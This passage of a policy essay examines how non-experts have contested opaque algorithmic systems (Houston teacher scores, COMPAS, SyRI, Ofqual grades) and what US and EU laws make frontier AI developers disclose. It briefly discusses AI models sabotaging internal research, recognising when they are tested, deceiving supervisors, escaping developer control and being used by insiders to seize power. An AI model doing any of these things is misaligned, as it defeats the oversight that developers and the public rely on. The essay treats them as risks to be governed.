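The obvious worry about public input is that most people know little about AI. After pilot studies for the 2023 experiment produced poor data, the organisers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. They noted that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the screening may have excluded a large minority. Those people were also subject to AI's effects. Even Williams, a critic of enlightened elites, accepted that people might want different things if they knew more.

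The public's ignorance is a better reason to inform people than to ignore them. Luban points out that anyone who would exclude the public for its ignorance must also show that its leaders are wiser, which depends on how they got their positions. The heads of AI companies mostly got theirs by building products and raising money. They presumably understand the technology far better than the public does, but that process doesn't select for skill at weighing one group's interests against another's. John Stuart Mill argued that having to explain oneself is useful even before an unqualified audience, because it forces people to work out in advance what they will say.

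Whoever runs a consultation can steer it. The 2023 organisers wrote 21 statements to start the voting and based seven of them on Anthropic's principles. They argue, plausibly, that this made little difference among 275 statements. A less scrupulous company could choose questions that avoid its most controversial plans, then advertise the result as democratic approval. Chinen quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas on citizens who lack access to important knowledge and are "placated with symbolic politics". One can usually tell a serious consultation from a show by whether the company promised beforehand to act on the result, or at least to explain publicly why it did not. A developer can make that promise without revealing anything a thief could use.

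Publicity can also make discussion worse. James Madison thought that the delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 could change their minds because they met in private. The Encyclopedia cites evidence that central bank advisers are less willing to dissent when the bank publishes their minutes, and a study in which industry lobbyists in Europe appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. This is a fair reason to let a company's safety staff argue in private about whether to release a model, but not to hide what they decided or the evidence they used. Even Brian Kogelmann, whose book *Secret Government* is about the harm that publicity does, grants that openness can make it harder for special interests to capture government, according to the Independent Institute's review.

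The most persuasive alternative to public input is to rely on elected representatives. They can hire experts, question executives under oath and read confidential material that would be dangerous to publish. Voters can also remove these representatives from office. On questions such as how well a company guards its weights, a legislative committee would almost certainly reach a better decision than a thousand people answering a poll.

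Representatives can only make decisions about what they know, and for now developers largely choose what to tell them. American legislators also answer only to Americans, while the leading American models affect people everywhere. Someone in Nairobi cannot vote in the elections that decide how the US regulates OpenAI. Most of the world's population has almost no say beyond what published values, warnings about risk and the occasional international consultation give them.

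## How non-experts have contested systems they could not inspect

People who had no part in designing a system can still challenge what it does to them. A challenge counts as contestation only if it obliges someone to answer it, or to reconsider or correct the decision, which a letter of complaint usually does not. Between 2014 and 2020, teachers in Texas, a convicted man in Wisconsin, civil rights groups in the Netherlands and school leavers in England challenged formulas that hardly any of them could have explained. Three of the four formulas were secret. The Texan, Dutch and English challengers largely got what they wanted, but the man in Wisconsin lost.

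### A score that nobody could recompute

In the 2011–12 school year Houston's school district began rating teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the average across Texas. The software company SAS calculated each teacher's score and divided it by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the score was:

index = score / standard error

Teachers were placed in the lowest of five groups if their index, which was their score divided by its standard error, fell below −2. A teacher with a score of −1.5 would be in that group if the standard error was 0.74 (an index of −2.03) but not if it was 0.76 (−1.97). The district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract, and it wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

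SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it to the teachers or even to the district, which did not check the scores itself. In 2014 the teachers' union and several teachers sued. They argued that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of having effective teachers, that the system was too vague for teachers to know how to improve, that it treated teachers unequally, and that teachers could not properly answer an accusation based on a score they could not check.

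In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas allowed only the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to proceed. The challenge to the scoring system's purpose failed partly because one of the teachers' experts agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The US Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods as long as they are not irrational.

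On procedure, the district admitted that teachers could not recompute a score. The teachers' expert had failed to do so too, despite seeing far more of the code than a teacher could. A score might also be wrong because of an error in someone else's data, since each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' students. The district had told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay to reanalyze the whole district and everyone else's results might change. The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests. A laboratory had destroyed their samples, so they could not have them retested, and the appeals court had overturned their dismissals.

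SAS did not have to reveal anything. The court held that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair hearing, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The ruling only allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial, but the district settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the national union, AFT, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. The district also paid $237,000 of the local union's legal fees, American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

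The teachers' victory was narrow because the court considered a score accurate if SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The district could probably have kept dismissing teachers based on a formula that measured teaching badly, as long as it let them verify the arithmetic.

### Who has to prove what

The state of Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to estimate the risk of further crimes. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

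Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept secret how it weighted each factor. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal without dissent. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Loomis could have corrected a miscounted arrest, but he had no way to check whether COMPAS gave his 12 arrests too much weight.

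Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, but the two sides could not agree on how it did so. He believed it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men. The burden of proof made his challenge harder, because he had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the sentencing judge had actually relied on his sex. The court found that he had not met that burden.

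The judges were not experts either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Yet they refused a brief from Northpointe, even though, Abrahamson wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get".

Loomis's case did change the rules for others. Wisconsin judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and each report must carry written warnings that the weighting is secret, that nobody has validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities. But a judge who reads these warnings still doesn't know how much to discount a score. Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court with questions about both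 secrecy and bias, which SCOTUSblog lists in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, but the court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

A Dutch court treated secrecy differently when several civil rights groups, two authors and a trade union federation challenged the law behind SyRI. This system let the government combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including tax, housing and benefits records, and flag people for possible fraud. The government kept the risk indicators and the model secret because it feared people would adjust their behaviour. It did not have to tell people it had flagged them, and it could keep a report on them for two years.

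The Hague District Court (2020) agreed with the government that fraud was serious enough to justify a tool of this kind. It also rejected the argument that the government first had to prove that SyRI worked. But European human rights law required the government to show that the intrusion into people's private lives was proportionate, and it could not do so while keeping the system secret. The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The court said it could not assess this description because the government had disclosed neither the model nor any other information that anyone could objectively verify. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent bias against poor people or immigrants. It ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

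Loomis knew about as little as the Dutch groups did, but the Wisconsin court held that lack of information against him, while the court in The Hague held it against the government. The cases also differ in other ways, since Loomis was contesting only his own sentence, for which the judge had given other reasons, and the Dutch groups were contesting a whole law. Still, the burden of proof probably matters more than any other rule to people who cannot see inside a system, because it determines who loses when nobody can establish the facts.

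The Dutch ruling did not require the government to publish everything. The court wrote that the law did not provide insight into the model "or at least" further safeguards to make up for the lack of it, so a credible independent check might have been enough. The ruling also did not end the practice of combining records. In December 2020 the lower house of parliament passed a bill on wider data sharing that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

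### When everyone can see the results

England's government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For groups of more than 15, Ofqual ignored the estimates. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If one in 20 physics students at a school usually failed, the student ranked last out of 20 was likely to fail, even if the teacher had predicted a C. Groups of five or fewer got their teachers' grades, and groups of six to 15 got a mixture of the teachers' grades and the calculated ones.

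Ofqual published the method in a report of more than 300 pages on August 13, the day students received their A-level results. Few students can have read it, but they could see when their grades were lower than their teachers had predicted, as nearly 40% were. The share of top grades (A and A*) rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only about 2 at ordinary state schools, known as comprehensives. Students protested outside the education ministry, and some prepared legal challenges. On August 17 the government gave way and let every student keep the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's prediction.

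Statisticians and journalists could use the published report to quickly trace part of the gap to the rule for small groups, which favoured private schools because their classes tend to be smaller and teachers' estimates were generous. Earlier scrutiny might have caught the problem in time. In April the Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two independent experts, but the offer came to nothing because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought too restrictive.

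The official appeals process helped students much less than the protests did. Only schools could appeal, and they could not do so just because a student deserved a better grade. The protests also did not establish that the teachers' estimates were accurate. Those estimates raised the share of top A-level grades to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, and universities had to find room for many more qualified students. Ofqual's critics had shown that it was unfair to base someone's grade on former students' results. Anyone can understand that objection, and no improvement in the statistics would have fully answered it.

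Results can also reveal a disparity without settling whether it is unfair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of thousands of people in a Florida county with their later records. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then showed why both claims could be true. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders whom the program rates high-risk. Then the share of harmless people it wrongly rates high-risk is

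p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If 60% of the people a program flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend, then it wrongly flags 40% of the non-reoffenders in a group where half reoffend and 27% in a group where 40% do. A program that is equally reliable for both groups therefore has to wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate of reoffending. ProPublica found the disparity without access to the formula, and statisticians have no special authority on whether equal reliability or equal rates of false accusation matter more.

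### The objections they relied on

None of the main objections in these cases required anyone to read code:

| Objection | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| The results are wrong or lopsided | England | Wisconsin, where evidence of bias led only to a warning |
| The tool does not suit its purpose | Wisconsin, where judges may not use the scores to set the length of a sentence | Houston and The Hague |
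| The procedure is unfair | Houston and The Hague | Wisconsin; England, where few could appeal |
| The people vouching for it have an interest in it | Nowhere decisively | All four |
| The other side should have to prove its case | The Hague | Wisconsin |

Conflicts of interest were easy to find, though no case depended on them. Houston judged its school principals partly on whether the district got rid of enough low-scoring teachers, so the people best placed to doubt a score had a reason not to. The Dutch inspectorate that validated SyRI's risk models also ran the analyses. Three people working for Northpointe wrote one of the favourable studies of COMPAS. The chairman of Ofqual also led the government's advisory body on data ethics, which might otherwise have been an obvious critic. Outsiders can use a conflict of interest to decide which assurances to discount, though it does not prove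 that a formula is wrong.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

People often have no result to point to and must decide which expert to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a non-expert can use: the arguments the experts make against each other; whether other experts agree; how qualified judges have rated the experts' competence, including by awarding degrees and prizes; the experts' interests and biases; and their track records.

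A layperson may not be able to follow an argument but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating the original claim. Goldman admitted that this test is imperfect, since a quick and fluent speaker may just be a good performer. He trusted track records more. For example, anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking up on the day, even though only an astronomer can calculate when one will happen.

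Goldman also warned that agreement counts only if the experts reach it at least partly independently. Suppose an assessor would call a system safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. Someone who was 50% confident that the system was safe should be 75% confident after one favourable verdict. Three independent favourable verdicts would raise this to 96%. If the second and third assessors merely repeat the first one's verdict, confidence should stay at 75%.

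Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), turned similar ideas into criteria that she thought anyone with a secondary education and web access could apply. She argued that people should ask how much relevant expertise someone has, from none to leadership in the field. They should look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or misrepresenting opponents. They should check whether the expert behaves responsibly, by submitting work to peer review and dropping claims that others have refuted. Finally, they should find out whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Anderson applied her criteria to climate change and thought they gave a clear answer.

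But climate scientists publish their data and argue in public, and most of Anderson's criteria depend on that. Secrecy about an unreleased AI model takes away much of the evidence:

| Evidence | In a public scientific dispute | For an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments between experts | Critics can attack the actual results | Critics mostly have to argue from earlier models |
| Agreement | Many groups work independently | The people who agree often share an employer and the same tests |
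| Competence | Degrees, publications, reputation | Much the same |
| Interests | Funding and affiliations | Plain: the company gains from using the model |
| Track record | Predictions that anyone can check | Public for released models, mostly hidden for internal ones |

When an AI company is secretive, its researchers' competence and interests are the easiest things for outsiders to judge. The researchers probably know more about the model than anyone else, which is a reason to trust them, but they also have the most to gain from calling it safe. A layperson who can learn nothing further has no good way to weigh their competence against their interests. It would be reasonable to trust the company's experts on how a test works and to withhold judgement on whether the model passed it.

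### How AIDS activists learned enough to argue

Laypeople can also try to become experts. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein described how American AIDS activists did so in the late 1980s. Many began with no scientific training. They read journals and trial protocols, went to conferences, compiled glossaries and got sympathetic scientists to teach them. At first they learned the vocabulary mainly so that researchers could not dismiss them, but they soon found that some of their criticisms were sound.

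Early AIDS drug trials often gave some patients a placebo, barred participants from taking other medicines and accepted only people with similar medical histories. Researchers thought this produced clean data. Activists replied that dying people would not obey such rules. In the first large trial of the drug AZT, some patients had their capsules analysed to learn whether they were getting the placebo, and some shared their pills with others. Activists argued that a trial that let people take the medicines keeping them alive would get more honest cooperation, and that its results would apply to the varied patients doctors actually treat. Some leading biostatisticians came to agree. Researchers loosened many entry rules and allowed more use of other medicines, and activists won voting seats on committees of the government's main network for AIDS trials.

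They could not have done this from published papers alone. They had the trial protocols, so they knew what researchers planned while the plans could still be changed, and they knew from experience what patients were actually doing. Some scientists were willing to meet them, and they eventually gained a formal place in the discussion. They also had leverage, because no trial could succeed unless patients were willing to join and follow the rules.

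Epstein described problems as well as successes. The activists who mastered the science grew distant from those who had not, and the most prominent of them were often well-educated white men, who did not represent everyone with AIDS. Some who had pushed for quick approval of new drugs later worried that nobody knew how well the drugs worked, and began to ask for larger and longer trials.

People who want to influence AI development lack most of these advantages. There is plenty of published research on AI safety, and an amateur can learn a good deal by experimenting on open-weight models. But a developer can run a model internally without the public's cooperation, whereas researchers needed patients for their trials. Outsiders also see no equivalent of a trial protocol in advance. A developer's employees have more leverage, if the rules for whistleblowers protect them.

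### Describing a system and justifying it

The Houston teachers stopped the district from using scores that they never understood. Recent research helps explain why this is possible by distinguishing between explaining how a system reached a decision and justifying why the decision is acceptable. A complete description of COMPAS might show exactly how much 12 arrests add to a score, but not why a court should treat someone more harshly because of that score.

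Researchers disagree about whether people need an explanation to contest a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which reviews public submissions on the subject, concludes that they do, but finds little discussion of what the explanation should contain. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) requires only useful information. For example, someone who learns that a model's prediction in their case was very uncertain has a good argument for overturning the decision, even if they don't know how the model made it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that some kinds of evidence are enough to change a decision on ethical or legal grounds.

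The lower standard fits the cases better. The English students had a grade and a teacher's prediction, which is information but hardly an explanation. Still, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) adds that people also need the reasons for building and using the system. An account of how a formula works does little to help someone who thinks a school district should not dismiss teachers by formula.

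Disclosure can also fail to help the public. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses the accounting scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it.

In November 2025, Canada's federal government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and concluded that the register offered "visibility without contestability". About 86% of the systems were for government employees. Most entries described what a system could do and how much work it would save, but they rarely described how staff learned to use it, how often it might be wrong or how an official should weigh its output. One border agency system draws on 28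 banks of personal data to flag risky travellers, and its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications, does not appear under that name.

Das and colleagues studied only the register, so some departments may have good appeal procedures that it leaves out. The register is of some use to journalists, who now know which departments to ask. But a traveller stopped by a border officer could read all 409 entries without learning whether they had been flagged by a system or how to object.

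A government can promise to inform people without giving them a right to be informed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 AI policy documents from 19 American states, looking most closely at North Carolina. That state directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says this creates no enforceable right, so a person whom an agency fails to notify can do nothing about it. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI, but its 2025 replacement dropped that requirement while keeping the inventories of AI systems.

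### What carries over to frontier systems

All four cases involved governments, which owe people fair procedures and respect for their private lives under constitutions or treaties. A private developer generally does not owe the public a hearing under those rules. If a housing office uses a frontier model to reject a family's application, the family can challenge the office much as the teachers challenged their district, and the office cannot use its supplier's trade secrets as a defense. This is the easiest kind of case because there is a decision, a person it harmed and a public body that has to answer for it.

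The riskiest uses of frontier systems may lack all of these. When a company uses an unreleased model to help build a stronger one, it makes no decision about any particular person. If something goes wrong, it may harm millions of people who could not have known beforehand that they would be affected. Outsiders have no product to test, and they have no results to compare in the way the English students compared their grades. Waiting for visible results would also be unwise if the first bad result could be a catastrophe.

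Challengers have not always needed a finished decision or an identified victim. The Houston court let teachers seek an order against the policy without waiting to be dismissed, because they faced a realistic danger of losing their jobs. The Dutch groups got the SyRI law struck down without identifying anyone the system had wrongly flagged. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 interviewed experts on AI regulation and design distinguished between individual and collective challenges, and between challenges inside and outside the courts. A collective challenge outside the courts seems the most promising model for frontier AI, because it requires neither a finished decision nor an individual victim.

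Courts also have long experience with experts they cannot follow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American law has made expert agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose what a review requires, so that a judge can examine an agency's reasoning without redoing its science. Judges can still defer to an agency when they do not understand it. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The process is also slow. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the American air pollution standard for fine particles, which changed one number. It drew 700,000 comments, needed a 200-page introduction and took three years, a period in which an AI developer may release several models.

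### A resident's objection

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model is too dangerous to sell but safe for its own researchers to use. It adds that the model completed 1,000 test tasks without trying to sabotage its work. A retired teacher in the same city doubts this, but she can't program, and the company won't show her the model.

A non-expert can start by asking what the company means by "safe", because keeping a model inside the company guards against misuse by customers but not against a model that deceives its supervisors.

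She can also ask whether the test supports the claim. If the model sabotaged 0.3% of tasks, the company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 1,000 clean tests in a row (0.997^1000), so the result cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At 100,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 acts of sabotage daily. The real rate may well be zero, but the company is asking everyone else to accept the risk, so it seems fair to require better evidence from the company than from the resident. The company should also explain why it expects the model to behave the same way outside tests, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

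She can also ask who approved the decision, whether anyone on the safety staff disagreed, whether that person could have stopped it, and whether someone with no stake in the company has checked the results. The company could answer all of these without helping a thief. It might reasonably refuse to publish the test tasks, since the answers could end up in the training data of later models.

Someone without technical training can make a serious objection, though she may be wrong. The company might have much stronger evidence than it published, and if it does, her questions give it a reason to say so.

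Nobody has to reply to the resident. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest testing any set of rules by asking who is affected, what harm someone is tracking, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct it. In this example, potentially everyone is affected, and the company tracks whatever harms it chooses. The resident can write to the company, a newspaper or her legislator, but she has no formal place to complain, and in practice only the company can change the decision. A court would probably dismiss her case because she cannot show that the model has harmed her or is about to.

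The resident's objection would become contestation only if someone outside the company had a duty to examine the evidence and publish a reasoned answer, and the power to make the company change course. One answer could deal with everyone who raised the same point, and residents could act through a larger organisation, as Houston's teachers did through a union with more than 6,000 members. This would help address two concerns the company could fairly raise, that it cannot debate every worried resident and that rivals might submit objections just to slow it down. The resident would not need to see the model herself, as long as whoever answered her had been able to examine it.

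## What the law makes developers publish and lets them withhold

A member of the public who doubts a developer's safety claim has more legal support than in 2024, though nobody is yet required to answer them. California's SB 53 has required AI companies to publish documents about catastrophic risk since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages over 2027 and 2028. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025.

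Under the three American laws, a developer that releases a frontier model must tell the public how to contact it, but it doesn't have to reply. The teacher can also report a dangerous incident to the state. Officials must review developers' incident reports, but they may ignore hers. If a company breaks the main rules, only the state's attorney general can sue it for a penalty.

### Who must publish what

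The American laws are similar. New York's legislators replaced much of their own text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Californian statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's computing threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and the EU has lighter duties for smaller general-purpose models.

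| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| For the public | Safety framework; a report on each released model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; some summaries of safety documents |
| For authorities only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Technical documentation; full safety framework and model reports |
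| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

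All three states also shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A safety framework describes how a company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, and how it protects unreleased weights. The report on each model summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. The company must publish this report by the time it releases the model. In 2025, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and OpenAI published no system card at all for GPT-4.1. A large developer that did either with a new frontier model would now break Californian law.

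None of the American laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. Each company writes its own framework and must then follow it, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which at least gives critics a dated record of the change.

The EU relies more on its regulator, the AI Office. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the office their full safety documents and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce risk. But the act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they train on, about which they have disclosed very little. SB 53 and the two similar laws have no such rule, although a separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training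 data.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's original bill would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company that breaks the American rules more than the fine would.

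Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the laws cover, because few developers disclose how much computing power they used in training. A developer that learns to train more efficiently could build one of the world's most capable models without reaching 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

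### Which dangers count

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois copied this definition.

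The reporting rule covers some of the dangers cited in arguments about secrecy much better than others. If a spy copies a model's weights, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that loses its best model to a foreign government might therefore have nothing to report until someone gets hurt. The EU's code is stricter, and gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights.

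The definition also mostly leaves out takeovers by insiders. A chief executive who used an obedient model to gain power would be supervising it, and the model would not be escaping anyone's control. But the framework must at least describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders.

SB 53 leaves the most room for secrecy when the federal government is involved. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes the federal government's lawful activities, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could probably keep a project secret by requiring secrecy in the contract.

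### Why California chose disclosure

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". It argued that the industry discloses too little about how it acquires data, how it tests and secures its models, and what happens after release. More disclosure, it argued, would let customers, voters and legislators make better decisions, help hold companies to account and strengthen competition.

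The report acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, and this uncertainty is probably the best argument for starting with disclosure. A legislature that does not know which safety measures work would have trouble choosing which ones to require, but it can require companies to show what they do, then learn from the results.

Bommasani and colleagues concede that this approach has drawbacks. Any threshold for whom a rule covers is imperfect, and companies face a heavier burden if every state writes different rules. They also want policymakers to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, which rules out demanding everything that might be useful.

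The report suggests that disclosure alone will not be enough. Published information comes from the companies, so someone else has to verify it, and the report's case studies of consumer products and energy support independent checks of an industry's claims about its own risks. The report also recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, who can reveal what a company leaves out. It recommends a system for reporting harm after release, and authorities with the power to act on those reports, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm.

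SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the annual independent audit in SB 315 goes significantly further than the Californian and New York laws.

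### What a company may black out

All three states let a company redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the full text for five years.

Three of these grounds address co-option and misuse, but the exemption for trade secrets mainly protects revenue. That exemption is also partly circular, because hiding information helps it qualify as a trade secret. A trade secret is roughly information that its owner takes care to hide and that is valuable because competitors don't have it.

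Nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. The attorney general could challenge one later, which is why the five-year rule matters. In Illinois the auditor will see the unredacted documents, but the company sends the state a redacted audit report, like the one it publishes. So a private auditor may know more about a developer than the officials who enforce the law do.

These rules partly satisfy Thompson's test for a democratic secret. Elected legislators openly decided which kinds of information developers may withhold, and in SB 53 they explained that incident reports are confidential because publishing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response. But the rules set no date for making redacted passages public, even though most AI secrets lose their value within months.

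### Anthropic's report of August 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that revealed an unreleased system, Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. Anthropic also published a review of the report by its own model, Claude. The review objected that Anthropic had redacted one incident entirely, although the review rated that incident among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

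Anthropic usually explains its redactions in a general note. In an earlier risk report, it said it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal sensitive business information without benefiting the public enough to make up for it. The second ground is broader than the law's, because not all commercially sensitive information is a trade secret. But it also requires the company to weigh the public's interest, which the law does not. Readers can't tell from a general note which ground applies to a particular redaction.

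Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's earlier redactions. Anthropic showed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, all the redacted text in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's next report, in February 2026, had an appendix listed in the table of contents only as "Appendix redacted". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that METR could see but the public could not.

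In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request an external review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. The August redactions therefore seem to have had no outside check comparable to METR's, and the best-known objection to them came from Anthropic's own product.

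A reader can still learn a lot from the August report. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview 54.8%. According to an article on Webull, the company also admitted that reasoning traces had accidentally influenced the rewards in an estimated 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outsiders need that figure to judge how faithfully the traces reflect the models' reasoning. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, now thinks Anthropic reveals a good deal that it did not have to.

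But readers cannot judge whether the missing incident should change Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misaligned models is low. Senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level, so a single informative incident could matter. Without giving a thief much help, Anthropic could have stated whether the incident happened in training, testing or use, whether it harmed anyone, what the company changed afterwards and why the details had to stay secret.

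SB 53's rules on redaction may not apply to this redaction, because they cover only documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, and much of what Anthropic wrote about Model 2 was voluntary. It is awkward to criticise a voluntary disclosure too harshly, because the company could respond by publishing less next time. A company that publishes 186 pages with one incident missing invites more complaints than one that publishes nothing about its internal models. A legal minimum for every company would remove this incentive to publish less.

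### Models that stay inside the company

In all three states, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, alter or copy. A company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

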